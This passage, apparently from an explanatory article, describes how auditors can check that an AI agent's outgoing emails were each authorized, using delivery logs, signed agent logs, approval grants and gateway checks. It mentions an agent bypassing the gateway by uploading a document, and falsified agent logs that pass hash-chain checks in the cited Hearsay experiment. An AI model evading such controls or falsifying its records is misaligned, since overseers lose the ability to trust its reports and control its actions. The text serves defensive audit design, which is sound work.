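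Finding a grant for every logged email proves much less. It shows that L ⊆ G, but S may contain emails that are not in L. The auditor also needs a set D that is certain to contain all of S. The delivery log can provide D if every external email must pass through the gateway. If every relevant email in D has a grant, then S ⊆ D ⊆ G, and the records support the claim. If 199 of 200 deliveries were matched to grants but the grant record for the last one was lost, the verdict would still be undecidable.

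Using D can also raise questions about emails that are not in S. For example, the fourth email in state E is in D, but the auditor does not know whether the agent sent it. The whole argument fails if the agent can bypass the gateway, such as by uploading the document to a website. The corollaries' conditions are necessary for the evidence to support a claim, but not sufficient.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method. They propose a test that would involve planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and re-signing a shortened agent log. Auditors would then apply the method, and the test would measure their correct verdicts, their false accusations and the time each check took.

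### Signed logs and individual approvals

A signed, tamper-evident log is good evidence about the entries it contains. If the agent's signed log includes tx-23, the firm will find it hard to deny that the agent sent that email. AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident for similar reasons. But the third corollary still applies, and all 28 falsified logs in the Hearsay experiment passed their hash chain check. Zhao and colleagues advise a buyer who hears the phrase "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

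Having a person approve every action individually is probably safer than batch approval for a rare, large payment. For frequent actions, Zhao and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Claude Code's users paid less attention as permission prompts mounted up, which gives some reason to worry. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of this bias, and a log of 500 approval clicks is not evidence that they did either. Article 14 takes effect on the same dates as Article 12.

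P-7 allows batch approvals, but each grant still names the recipient and the hash of every attachment. A manager could therefore approve ten documents for one outside lawyer at once, and an auditor could later match each delivery to the list. The documents would have to be final first, since any edit changes the hash. The manager could also give a long list as little attention as a long series of prompts, so the firm would need to keep batches short enough to read. Neither batch nor individual approval shows what the person understood, as the Bybit signers found.

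Zhao and colleagues recommend that the firm's gateway check for a matching grant before it delivers an email, so that the grant can help prevent an unapproved delivery as well as help an auditor afterwards. The gateway already computes the attachment's hash and has the recipient's address, so it could have compared both with the authorization server's records and held back tx-23.
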